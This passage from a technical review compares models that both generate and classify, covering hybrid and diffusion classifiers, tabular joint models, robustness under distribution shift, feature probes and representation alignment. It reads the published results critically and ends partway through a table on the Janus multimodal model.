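The generative loss also did not reduce errors on altered images. Yin and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models on 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. The average error was 19.6% for the adversarially trained classifier, 19.8% for the hybrid and 21.8% for the hybrid with more steps. The comparison is useful because all three models had the same adversarial training, but it covers only one data set and one kind of shift.

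### The results side by side

Robust accuracy in this table is accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 on the CIFAR datasets and 3.0 on ImageNet. A dash means the comparison has no figure. The merged diffusion experts are the two networks that Esfandiari and colleagues combined.

| Data | Model | Year | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JEM | 2019 | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
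| CIFAR-10 | JEM++ | 2021 | 94.1% | – | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SADA-JEM | 2022 | 95.5% | 31.9% | 9.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | EGC | 2023 | 95.9% | – | 3.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deja and colleagues' diffusion hybrid | 2023 | 96.4% | – | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual adversarial training, 40 steps | 2026 | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual adversarial training, 50 steps | 2026 | 90.7% | 74.7% | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | Joint Flow Matching | 2026 | 90.7% | – | 33.55 |
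| CIFAR-10 | *Specialist:* Wide ResNet | 2016 | 95.6% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | *Specialist:* adversarially trained classifier | 2020 | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | *Specialist:* EDM, given class labels | 2022 | – | – | 1.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | *Specialist:* merged diffusion experts | 2025 | – | – | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | EGC | 2023 | 77.9% | – | 4.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dual adversarial training, 45 steps | 2026 | 65.8% | 45.9% | 10.73 |
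| CIFAR-100 | *Specialist:* Wide ResNet | 2016 | 79.5% | – | – |
| ImageNet | EGC | 2023 | 78.9% | 13.6% | 6.05 |
| ImageNet | Dual adversarial training, ResNet-50, 15 steps | 2026 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.87 |
| ImageNet | Dual adversarial training, ConvNeXt-L | 2026 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.29 |
| ImageNet | *Specialist:* adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L | 2023 | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.46 |
| ImageNet | *Specialist:* VAR-d30, an autoregressive generator | 2024 | – | – | 1.73 |

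EGC is the best evidence here that one network can do both jobs well. On CIFAR-10 it was as accurate as a Wide ResNet of similar size, and its image quality was close to that of a diffusion model from the same period. Larger classifiers with more pretraining are considerably more accurate.

The accuracy and FID in a row also depend on which checkpoint the researchers kept. Yin and colleagues chose the one with the best FID, while McAlister and Szymanski chose the one with the best classification accuracy. Yin and colleagues also obtained a CIFAR-10 model with 92.5% accuracy and an FID of 10.0 by changing the weights on the two losses, so their method's best accuracy and best samples came from different versions.

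The ConvNeXt-L's robust accuracy rose from 33.4% to 56.4% because joint training switched to the type of attack used in the test, not because the network learned to generate images. The original classifier had been trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately. When Yin and colleagues kept that type in joint training, robust accuracy against the test attacks stayed at 33.4%.

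The models did not use the same data either. Dual adversarial training starts its samples from real photographs outside the data set, both in training and in the FID test. For the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, the best number of generation steps was zero, so its FID of 44.46 is the score of the unaltered photographs. On CIFAR-10, starting from noise instead gave an FID of about 12.0, so the photographs helped but were not essential.

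The comparison of training times is also uneven. Yin and colleagues report 20 hours of joint training for the ConvNeXt-L, compared with the equivalent of 110 hours for LDM-4-G, a diffusion model with a slightly worse FID. The 20-hour figure excludes the adversarial training of the classifier they started from, which by their own formula for training time would have taken at least 55 hours on the same hardware. Including it reduces the advantage from more than fivefold to about one and a half times.

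FID has become less informative for the best generators. Some specialised ImageNet models of 2026 are trained directly to reduce the Fréchet distance in the features of chosen networks. *AdvFD* (2026) therefore reports, alongside FID, an average over the features of six networks and another over three networks not used in training. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) uses the same measures to help catch flaws that any single network might miss. The papers on EGC and dual adversarial training report only FID and the Inception Score. Both scores rely on an ImageNet classifier, so they may favour a generator that follows the gradient of another ImageNet classifier.

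### Tests on tabular data

The image results leave out the most practical comparison, between one joint model and two separate models that together use the same amount of computation. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (November 2026) made this comparison on 29 tabular data sets, measuring the total computation for fitting, predicting and generating. A prediction score of 0 means doing no better than the class frequencies, and 1 means perfect prediction. A generation score of 0 means drawing each column independently, and 1 means matching real rows. The overall score is the square root of the product of these two scores.

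| Tables | Limit on arithmetic operations | Best joint model | Best separate pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10¹¹ | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Small | 10¹³ | 0.786 | 0.770 |
| Small | none | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Large | 10¹² | 0.618 | 0.645 |
| Large | 10¹⁴ | 0.644 | 0.657 |
| Large | none | 0.644 | 0.679 |

A joint model clearly won only on small tables with a medium budget. In other settings, the best pair of a generator and a separate classifier matched or beat it, usually by a small margin. That pair often combined a joint model's generator with a classifier that needs little compute, such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

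Even the one win, by TabICL, is weak evidence about using one network for both tasks. TabICL generates a row column by column and then predicts its label. The study counts this as one joint model, but TabICL uses two separately pretrained networks, one to predict numbers and one to predict categories. The study also doesn't count the resources used to pretrain them.

The energy-based models provide a cleaner test, because the same network was also trained as a classifier alone. On the large tables, a JEM trained without Langevin sampling was 85.4% accurate, compared with 85.3% for the plain classifier and 82.7% for a JEM trained with Langevin sampling. On the small tables, both JEMs were slightly more accurate than the plain classifier and much better calibrated. The Langevin version had a label log-loss of 0.49, compared with 1.52 for the plain classifier. However, the plain classifier was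 trained without early stopping, dropout or weight decay, ordinary remedies for overfitting that might have brought the same benefit. XGBoost had a log-loss of 0.39 without any generative training.

The JEMs were weak generators, especially on the large tables, where a classifier could easily tell generated rows from real ones. The study did not test robustness or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. It mostly used default settings, so a tuned JEM might do better.

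The clearest conflict between generation and classification appeared in TabDiff, a diffusion model that classifies by Bayes' rule. On the large tables, the best generator and the best classifier were different checkpoints. Training for 8,000 epochs instead of 500 raised the generation score from 0.32 to 0.90 but lowered the prediction score from 0.34 to 0.25. On the small tables, longer training improved both scores.

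## Generative models used as classifiers, tested under distribution shift

TabDiff, the tabular model whose best generator and best classifier were different checkpoints, is one of a growing number of generative classifiers built on recent generative models. These classifiers learn p(x|y) and have no separate classification objective, so nobody has to choose how to weight classification against generation. They are slow, and on data similar to their training data they are often no more accurate than ordinary classifiers. Interest in them comes mainly from reports that they make fewer errors under distribution shift.

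### How a denoiser picks a label

A diffusion classifier adds random noise ε to the test image and chooses the label under which the network predicts that noise most accurately. Averaged over many noise draws and noise levels, the prediction error stands in for the likelihood:

log p(x|y) ≈ constant − average of ‖predicted noise − ε‖².

Li and colleagues' printed formula omits the minus sign before the error, which would make the worst-fitting label look the most probable, but their procedure correctly picks the label with the lowest error. With suitable weights on the noise levels, the average error gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The standard training loss uses different weights, so the classifier's score only approximates that bound.

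The right label reduces the error because it helps the network guess what is under the noise, but the reduction is small. For example, one noise draw might give an error of 0.412 for "land bird" and 0.408 for "water bird", while another gives 0.655 and 0.652. The error varies far more between draws than between labels. If each label had its own random noise, chance could easily determine which label got the lower error. Li and colleagues therefore use the same 100 draws for every label, so that most of this variation cancels.

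For text, the label token comes before the passage, and an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from those before it, gives

log p(x|y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, y),

in a single pass through the network for each label.

A two-class problem therefore takes two passes for text and 200 for images. FMoW, the satellite benchmark, has 62 classes, so 100 draws per class take 6,200 passes, and a second round adds more passes for the five best candidates. *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) compares the computation needed on 100 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 needed about 4 billion arithmetic operations per image, and a two-stage diffusion classifier needed about 415 trillion, or about 100,000 times as many.

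### Five benchmarks with shifted data

Li and colleagues compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five benchmarks, training every model from scratch. Four are the image sets Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 and FMoW. In the fifth, CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the subgroups depend on which demographic groups a comment mentions.

The baselines were standard training and three methods for reducing reliance on misleading cues. Learning from Failure trains one network to be biased and trains a second to focus on the examples the first gets wrong. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that an initial classifier fits badly. The third method, balancing the data, works best when someone has marked which examples contain the misleading cue, but here it could only balance the classes.

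The researchers chose hyperparameters and stopping points by accuracy on familiar data, averaged over the classes. They did not use worst-group accuracy or any shifted data, reasoning that people who deploy a classifier rarely know in advance how the data will change. Someone with subgroup labels can use stronger methods than these baselines.

In the table, accuracy under shift means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, accuracy on data from a new hospital for Camelyon17, and worst-region accuracy on data from later years for FMoW. Each discriminative figure is the best of the four baselines in that column, so the two discriminative figures in each row can come from different methods.

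| Benchmark | Under shift, best discriminative | Under shift, generative | Familiar data, best discriminative | Familiar data, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.9% | 79.4% | 90.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 68.9% | 69.4% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW | 31.8% | 35.8% | 52.1% | 62.8% |
| CivilComments | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy under shift on all five benchmarks, though its lead ranged from 46.5 points on Waterbirds to half a point on CelebA. Methods designed to reduce reliance on misleading cues gave inconsistent results. On Camelyon17, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice were both about 12 points less accurate than standard training.

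A classifier can do better on shifted data because it is better in general. To separate robustness to shift from general accuracy, researchers plot many models' accuracy under shift against their accuracy on familiar data and fit a line. A model above the line does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts, which is called "effective robustness". Li and colleagues found effective robustness clearly on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. They also found it on two other image benchmarks, Living-17 and Entity-30, whose test sets contain new subtypes of the training categories.

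On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers fell on the same line as the discriminative ones. The 46.5-point lead on Waterbirds is therefore about what one would expect from any classifier that reached 96.8% on familiar data. The lead is still useful to anyone who needs to classify those birds, but it isn't evidence that generative classifiers are especially resistant to shift.

On CivilComments, by contrast, the generative classifier had an overall error rate of 20.2%, more than twice the 9.4% from standard training. A discriminative classifier can also trade overall accuracy for accuracy on a subgroup, for example by lowering the score at which it labels a comment toxic. The 3.3-point gain in worst-group accuracy would be more convincing if it were measured against a discriminative classifier whose threshold had been adjusted to give the same 79.8% overall accuracy.

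### Is the objective responsible?

The generative and discriminative classifiers compared on images differ in more than their training objective. The generative classifier is a U-Net, a network that outputs an image, with 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative model, a ResNet-50, has 26 million. Li and colleagues tried larger ResNets and found no benefit on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. They conclude that size does not explain the difference in results. However, even the largest, a ResNet-152, has only about 60 million parameters, and a U-Net also differs from a ResNet in architecture.

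The diffusion model also works on compressed images. A pretrained autoencoder reduces each image from 256 by 256 pixels to a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position. The autoencoder had been trained on other data, so the generative models were not trained entirely from scratch. To test whether this pretraining helped, Li and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a linear method. They fitted it separately to each data set, and it reduced each patch of 8 by 8 pixels to four numbers.

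With the simple encoder, accuracy under shift rose from 90.8% to 93.8% on Camelyon17, and results also improved on CelebA. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which removes more than a third of the lead over the best baseline. Li and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder has no consistent effect. That is fair across the three data sets, but the autoencoder could still contribute a lot on Waterbirds. The drop could also have occurred because the simple encoder reduces each patch's 192 colour values to four dimensions, which discards detail that may help to identify a bird.

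On CelebA, a ResNet-50 pretrained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs did better than one trained from scratch but still lacked the generative classifier's effective robustness.

The cleanest test is on text, because there the same autoregressive architecture, with the same number of parameters, can be trained on three objectives. Two of them put the label token after the comment. One trains the model to predict only the label from the text, while the other also trains it to predict the comment, which adds an unconditional generative objective and makes the model a hybrid.

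| Objective on CivilComments | Familiar data | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

With the architecture fixed, switching to p(x|y) raised worst-group accuracy by 25.7 points, while adding a generative objective to a classifier changed almost nothing. This is discouraging for hybrids, which usually use the objective in the middle row. The benefit in this experiment came from using p(x|y) to make the decision, not from learning p(x) in a network that still predicts the label directly.

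Architecture also had a large effect. The discriminative model in the main comparison was an encoder, a transformer that reads the whole comment at once. With standard training, it reached 53.3% on the worst group, 17.6 points better than the autoregressive model trained on the same objective. The 25.7-point gain was therefore measured on an architecture that was a poor choice for a discriminative classifier.

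### Why a generative objective might resist shortcuts

Suppose most water birds in the training set appear over water. A discriminative network can label those pictures correctly from the background alone. Once it does so confidently, its loss on them is near zero, so they provide almost no further gradient. The remaining pictures, such as water birds over land, are few enough to memorize. The network can then fit the whole training set without learning what a water bird looks like.

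A generative network has to learn both the bird and the background, because it is trained to model the whole image. Li and colleagues looked for signs of this on CivilComments by measuring the length of the gradient from individual comments during training. In the discriminative model, the gradient soon vanished for comments on which the shortcut worked, and later shrank for the others. In the generative model, its length stayed similar for both groups and grew slightly.

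This fits their account but supports it only weakly. The likelihood of a single passage can always be higher, so its gradient need not vanish, whatever the model has learned about the label. Most of that gradient may concern word order and spelling. A model that learns both the shortcut and the right feature may also still rely on the shortcut, because Bayes' rule combines every feature that differs between the classes.

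### When the shortcut wins anyway

To find out how a generative classifier weighs a reliable feature against a shortcut, Li and colleagues studied a simple case with Gaussian data. The label y is −1 or +1, and the input has three parts:

- a core feature, drawn from a bell curve with mean y and standard deviation σ
- a shortcut feature, equal to y·B in 90% of examples and −y·B in the rest
- about a thousand noise features that have nothing to do with the label

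The discriminative method is logistic regression with no penalty on large weights. The generative method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class, using the same covariance matrix for all classes, and then classifies inputs with Bayes' rule.

With unlimited data, LDA's weight for each feature is the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. For the core feature, the weight is 2/σ². The shortcut has class means of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B/(0.36B²), or 4.4 if B = 1.

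When σ = 0.15, the core feature has a weight of 88.9 and easily outweighs the shortcut. When σ = 0.6, its weight is only 5.6. The classifier then gets an example with a misleading shortcut right only if the core feature is at least 0.8 on the correct side of zero, so it misclassifies 37% of such examples. Ignoring the shortcut would reduce that to 5%. But using the shortcut slightly raises overall accuracy on the familiar data, from 95.2% to 96.2%, so that data gives no reason to ignore it.

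Part of the problem is that LDA is misspecified. It models the shortcut as normally distributed, but the shortcut takes only two values. Bayes' rule, applied correctly, would give the shortcut a log-odds contribution of ln 9, or 2.2, and LDA gives it twice that. With the correct contribution, the error rate on the misleading examples would be about 16%.

Logistic regression has a different weakness when data are limited. With a thousand noise features and a few dozen examples, it can fit the exceptions to the shortcut by memorizing their noise, so training does little to reduce the weight on the shortcut. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments with σ = 0.15, logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of training examples, while LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples. With σ = 0.6, however, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression on both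 familiar and shifted data.

They then fixed the training set at 32 examples and varied the strength of the shortcut and the noise. When the noise was strong, LDA, the generative method, did better on both familiar and shifted data because logistic regression overfitted. When the noise was weak, logistic regression did better on both. In between, there were settings where logistic regression did better on familiar data and LDA did better under shift, but the reverse almost never happened.

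Li and colleagues place Waterbirds and FMoW in the region where the generative method wins throughout, and CelebA and CivilComments in the mixed region. They did so after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the shortcut's strength and the noise in real photographs are hard to measure. The analysis gives a plausible reason for the pattern, but an engineer can't yet use it to choose a method for a new data set. It does suggest that a generative classifier should do best when the feature that defines a class varies little within that class.

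### Autoregressive models and ImageNet

Chen, Inouye and Gao asked whether robustness to distribution shift extends beyond diffusion models. They built a classifier from a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which represents an image as a series of token grids from coarse to fine and predicts each grid from the coarser ones. For each label, the classifier computes the exact likelihood of the image's tokens in one pass.

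The basic version was only 83.3% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes. One reason was that a change too small to see could alter 69% of an image's tokens, which also changed the likelihood. Averaging over ten slightly perturbed copies raised accuracy to 88.3%. This is a practical example of the theory's prediction that small errors in density can decide the label.

Their final version used the coarse grids to rule out most classes with little computation, then averaged over three perturbed copies for the last few candidates. They also trained it further to raise the likelihood under the right label and lower it under wrong ones. They tested it on five sets of shifted images. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection process, ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings, and ImageNet-A contains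 photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong. The operations column shows billions of operations per image.

| Classifier | Operations | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 91.9% | 83.4% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 34.7% | 2.0% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 16.9 | 94.2% | 86.9% | 52.5% | 52.0% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Diffusion, two-stage | 415,056 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 38.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
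| VAR, final version | 4,649 | 89.3% | 79.3% | 33.1% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |

The VAR classifier beat the ResNet-50 only on the set of images chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The vision transformer beat the VAR classifier on every set, using a small fraction of the compute. The diffusion classifier did well on sketches but was worse than the ResNet-50 on V2, R and ObjectNet. Each shifted set had only ten images per class, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but most of these gaps are much larger.

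Only the diffusion model did well on sketches, so Chen, Inouye and Gao attribute its success to training on noisy images rather than to the generative objective. Their third type of generative classifier, a normalizing flow, also did badly on sketches, but it is a poor test because it was only 51.1% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

A text experiment supports the same conclusion. Kasa and colleagues removed random words or word fragments from the inputs of 12-layer classifiers and recorded how much they could remove before performance fell by 10%. They could remove 54% for a text diffusion model, 51% for a discriminative encoder and 38% for an autoregressive generative classifier. The ranking was the same when they replaced tokens with random ones. Learning to repair damaged inputs seems to make a classifier more robust to them. The autoregressive model was also less accurate than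 the encoder when labels were plentiful.

Noise training can't explain Li and colleagues' result on CivilComments, because the generative classifier there was autoregressive. The two sets of findings are compatible if they concern different problems. CivilComments contains a cue that predicts the label for most of the training data but fails for a known subgroup, as in the Gaussian analysis. ImageNet-R and Sketch change how everything looks, and a model that has learned the details of ordinary photographs has no obvious advantage there.

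Neither study repeats the five-benchmark comparison. Kasa and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Stanley and colleagues on synthetic brain images as further evidence that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts. An independent run of the original benchmarks, with matched architectures for images as well as text, would be more informative.

### Shape bias and the effect of blur

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) used three large text-to-image models, none of them trained as classifiers, to classify images. It scored each image under the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by each class name. Shape bias is measured on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. It is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

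People have a shape bias of 96% on average. The diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion had 99% and 93%, and Parti, an autoregressive model, had 92%. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 21%, and the most shape-biased discriminative model, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, had 87%.

The measure ignores every answer that matches neither cue. A model that named the shape in 30 of the 1,200 images and matched neither cue in the rest would score 100%. Accuracy was less remarkable across all 17 altered data sets, which include sketches, silhouettes and noisy images. Imagen was right 71% of the time and Parti 58%, while the large vision transformer reached 80%. CLIP, a discriminative model trained to match images with captions, also reached 71% when it averaged over 80 prompts.

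Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion noise hides fine texture and so makes a model rely more on shape. When they trained and tested a ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy on the altered images fell from 56% to 43%.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, proposed a simpler explanation for Imagen's result. Imagen had classified images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. The researchers shrank the inputs to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, in the same way and then enlarged them again. They also tried a Gaussian blur. Neither method required retraining.

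| Model and input | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 96% | 72% |

Blur also made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like than Imagen's. So a generative objective isn't necessary for a human-like shape bias, and Imagen's advantage over discriminative models is at least partly due to its small input images. But Wolff and colleagues did not test the other two generative models, Parti and Stable Diffusion. Shrinking can't explain those models' results in the same way, because they received larger images, 256 and 512 pixels wide respectively. They also differ from OpenCLIP in architecture and training data. When Chang Ortega and colleagues held both fixed in their sweep, shape bias was closest to people's at an intermediate mix of the two objectives.

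### Backgrounds and large objects

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Stable Diffusion 2 and an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder recognize objects from 20 ImageNet classes after various changes to the background of the photograph. If generative classifiers generally avoided shortcuts, these changes should have little effect on their accuracy.

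| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Altered colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Stable Diffusion lost 15 and 19 points on the altered backgrounds. OpenCLIP lost 5.5 and 7.4 points, although the paper's text gives a loss of about 2. Comparing losses in points is also uneven because OpenCLIP started with so few errors. With altered textures, OpenCLIP's error rate quadrupled, while Stable Diffusion's roughly tripled. Removing the background was a more revealing test. It barely affected OpenCLIP but more than doubled Stable Diffusion's error rate, so the diffusion classifier had been using the background to recognize the object.

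Fathi and colleagues trace this to the scoring rule, which adds up the prediction error over the whole image and so gives large regions more influence. Their maps show more error on the background than on the object. Error that is the same under every label cancels in the comparison, so the background affects the answer only when the label changes what the network predicts there, for example if "boat" makes it predict water.

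Object size had a similar effect. In scenes with several objects, the researchers compared a correct caption with one that misnamed a single object. When the wrong name replaced that of the largest object, which the correct caption named first, Stable Diffusion chose the correct caption 95% of the time. When the wrong name replaced that of a smaller object and the largest was named last, it chose correctly 59% of the time, compared with 77% for OpenCLIP. Closer analysis of the mistakes suggested that object size mattered more than word order. Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture and training objective, showed the same trends.

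These results are compatible with the ones on Waterbirds because the models learned from different data. The Waterbirds training set includes some birds on unusual backgrounds, so a generative model can learn that the background doesn't reliably predict the label. Captioned photographs from the web may contain too few such exceptions for many objects. As in the Gaussian example, a generative classifier uses whatever consistently accompanied the label in its training data, which can include the background.

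## Large pretrained models: how far learning to generate also teaches recognition

Large AI models now routinely generate and recognize. One system can describe a photograph, answer questions about it and draw a new one, and a language model can write an email or sort emails into spam and not spam. But "doing both jobs" can mean several things, so these examples don't settle whether one network can do both.

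One network may combine generation and recognition in three senses. Training it to generate may produce internal features from which a small added classifier can read the label. The same weights may generate or recognize depending on the prompt. Or the model may assign each input a probability density that is low when the input is unusual. A model can have the first two properties without the third. When a multimodal model answers a question about a photograph, it models the answer given the image, and its training on such examples has no term for how likely the image was. When it generates an image, it usually models the image given a prompt. A language model does assign a probability to any passage, but we can't infer from its skill at writing and classifying whether that probability is a good measure of how typical the passage is. The studies below measure features and skills, so they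 bear only on the first two senses.

### Reading labels from a generator's features

A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early example, attached linear classifiers to the layers of an image classifier. To probe a diffusion model, one adds a chosen amount of noise to an image, runs the network once and averages one layer's activations over the image to get a vector φ. The probe predicts label probabilities as softmax(Wφ + b), and training changes only W and b. The best noise level and layer vary, so *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), a study of plankton images, fits a probe for every combination and keeps the one that is most accurate on validation data. Unlike classification by denoising error, classifying an image with a trained probe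 takes one pass through the network, however many classes there are.

In *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) probed diffusion models that had learned to generate images without labels. On CIFAR-10 the probe was 95.9% accurate, about the same as the Wide ResNet in the benchmark comparison. Probing leaves the network frozen, so the quality of its samples doesn't change. For small photographs in ten classes, then, learning to generate images can give a network nearly everything a classifier needs.

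The result does not carry over fully to harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same approach reached 50.0%. *SODA* (2023) reports only 24.49% on ImageNet for an unconditional diffusion model. Its own method reached 72.24% by having the denoiser produce one view of an image from a compact code that an encoder made from a different view. Using different views instead of the same one twice added 17.12 percentage points, probably because details found in only one view are then less useful to store in the code.

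Even strong generators lag behind networks trained for recognition. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, probed SiT-XL, a 28-layer diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet for 7 million steps. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 20 and then fell quickly, which they attribute to the later layers modelling fine detail. Even the peak was well below the accuracy of DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels to produce features for recognition. SiT also receives class labels as input during training, an advantage that Xiang and colleagues' models lacked. A fair probe of such a network has to withhold the label, as *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) does by supplying an empty one.

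Predicting a single label per image may also be the wrong test of what generators learn. To draw a cat, a generator has to represent where its edges are, which an ImageNet probe doesn't measure. *CleanDIFT* (2024) describes diffusion features as dense in spatial information but sometimes inaccurate about meaning, and DINOv2 features as sparse but accurate.

A diffusion model's features may be useful more because it learns to remove noise than because it can generate images from scratch. *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) simplified a diffusion model until it largely resembled a classical denoising autoencoder, a network that only repairs corrupted inputs, and its features remained competitive. In the tests under distribution shift, the diffusion models' strengths also seemed to come from training on noisy inputs.

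### Recognition features help generators

Learning to recognize also helps generation, and this effect is larger. Yu and colleagues' method, REPA, adds a second loss to diffusion training. The diffusion network receives a noisy image, and a frozen DINOv2 computes features from the clean version. A small extra network predicts those features from the diffusion network's activations at one layer, and the loss rewards similarity between the predicted and real features at each patch.

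With this addition, SiT-XL reached an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 steps, while the ordinary version had an FID of 8.3 after 7 million. The step counts overstate the saving because they leave out the training of DINOv2. The aligned model also kept improving, reaching 5.9 after 4 million steps, so alignment improved image quality as well as training speed.

Yu and colleagues also varied which layer they aligned in a smaller, 24-layer model. They measured accuracy with a linear probe on the aligned layer.

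| Aligned layer | FID | Probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | – |
| 6 | 10.3 | 66.2% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 68.1% |
| 12 | 11.2 | 69.4% |
| 16 | 12.1 | 71.1% |

Any alignment greatly improved the images. Past layer 8, recognition improved but the images got worse, perhaps because fewer layers were left for fine detail. This looks like the trade-off in the flow experiments but is far milder. Part of the rise in accuracy may simply come from probing a deeper layer.

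Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later refined the method in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*. They found that alignment helps most where the diffusion model's features cannot linearly predict those of the recognition network. They choose the layer of the recognition network with the largest such gap and phase out the extra loss once the gap stops shrinking. On ImageNet, a small SiT trained this way had an FID of 18.02, better than with REPA or six other alignment methods.

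Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, went further and trained a model to generate the recognition features themselves. Most image generators work on the compressed output of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct pixels, and a linear probe on one widely used autoencoder is 8.0% accurate on ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with frozen DINOv2, whose features give 84.5%, and trained a decoder to turn those features back into pixels. The reconstructions had a better FID than the usual autoencoder's (0.49 compared with 0.62). DINOv2 had therefore kept much more visual detail than recognition required, which weakens the argument that a representation good for recognition must be too abstract for generation.

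Standard diffusion transformers still did badly on these features at first. A small one had an FID of 215.76, compared with 51.74 on the usual compressed images, and a large one had 23.08, compared with 7.13. Zheng and colleagues trace this to design choices suited to smaller representations, rather than to a conflict between recognition and generation. The usual schedule of noise levels ignores how many feature values each image patch has, and a decoder trained only on clean features works poorly on the slightly noisy ones that a diffusion model produces. The small network was also too narrow. If a network carries fewer values per patch (its width, d) than the features contain (n), some of the added noise cannot pass through it, and the loss cannot reach zero. For a model trained on a single image, Zheng and colleagues prove that the loss is at least (n − d)/n. This limit is 0.5 for d =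 384 and n = 768, where they measured 0.52, and 0.25 for d = 768 and n = 1,024, where they measured 0.27. When the width matched the features, the loss fell close to zero. A redesigned network with a wide final part reached an FID of 1.51 on ImageNet, or 1.13 with guidance, a technique that steers sampling towards better images.

DINOv2 stays frozen, so learning to generate cannot harm or improve its accuracy. The system uses one representation for both tasks but separate networks to recognize, generate and decode.

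### One set of weights for both tasks

The most impressive demonstration with shared weights is Vision Banana, described in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026). It is Google's commercial image generator Nano Banana Pro, lightly fine-tuned to give its answers as pictures. When prompted to mark every road in one colour and every person in another, it produces a coloured copy of the photograph, and a program assigns each pixel to the category with the nearest colour. On Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, it scored 69.9 for overlap with the correct regions, compared with 65.2 for SAM 3, a specialist model for this kind of task, and 84.2 for a model trained on Cityscapes itself. Human raters preferred Vision Banana's pictures to those of the original generator 53.5% of the time in one test and 47.8% in another, so it had lost little or nothing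 as a generator.

This shows that one set of weights can do both jobs at a high level, but not that learning to generate is what made the model good at recognition. Nano Banana Pro differs from SAM 3 in data, scale and architecture, and its fine-tuning data included photographs that other models had already segmented. The comparison also can't show whether learning to generate made recognition worse, because nobody outside the company can train the same network on recognition alone. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about research models. Most of them start from a pretrained language model, which makes it hard to separate the abilities the language model already had from those that joint training added.

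Ablations, which change one part of a model and retrain it, are more informative. *Janus* (2024) shaped the debate with one such test. Janus is a unified multimodal model, which handles both image understanding and image generation. It feeds a single language model through two visual encoders, one for each task. The paper compares this design with a single encoder for both tasks, using MMBench, a set of questions about images, and FID, computed on images generated from captions.

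| Visual encoder | Training | MMBench | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, shared | Understanding only | 62.1 | – |
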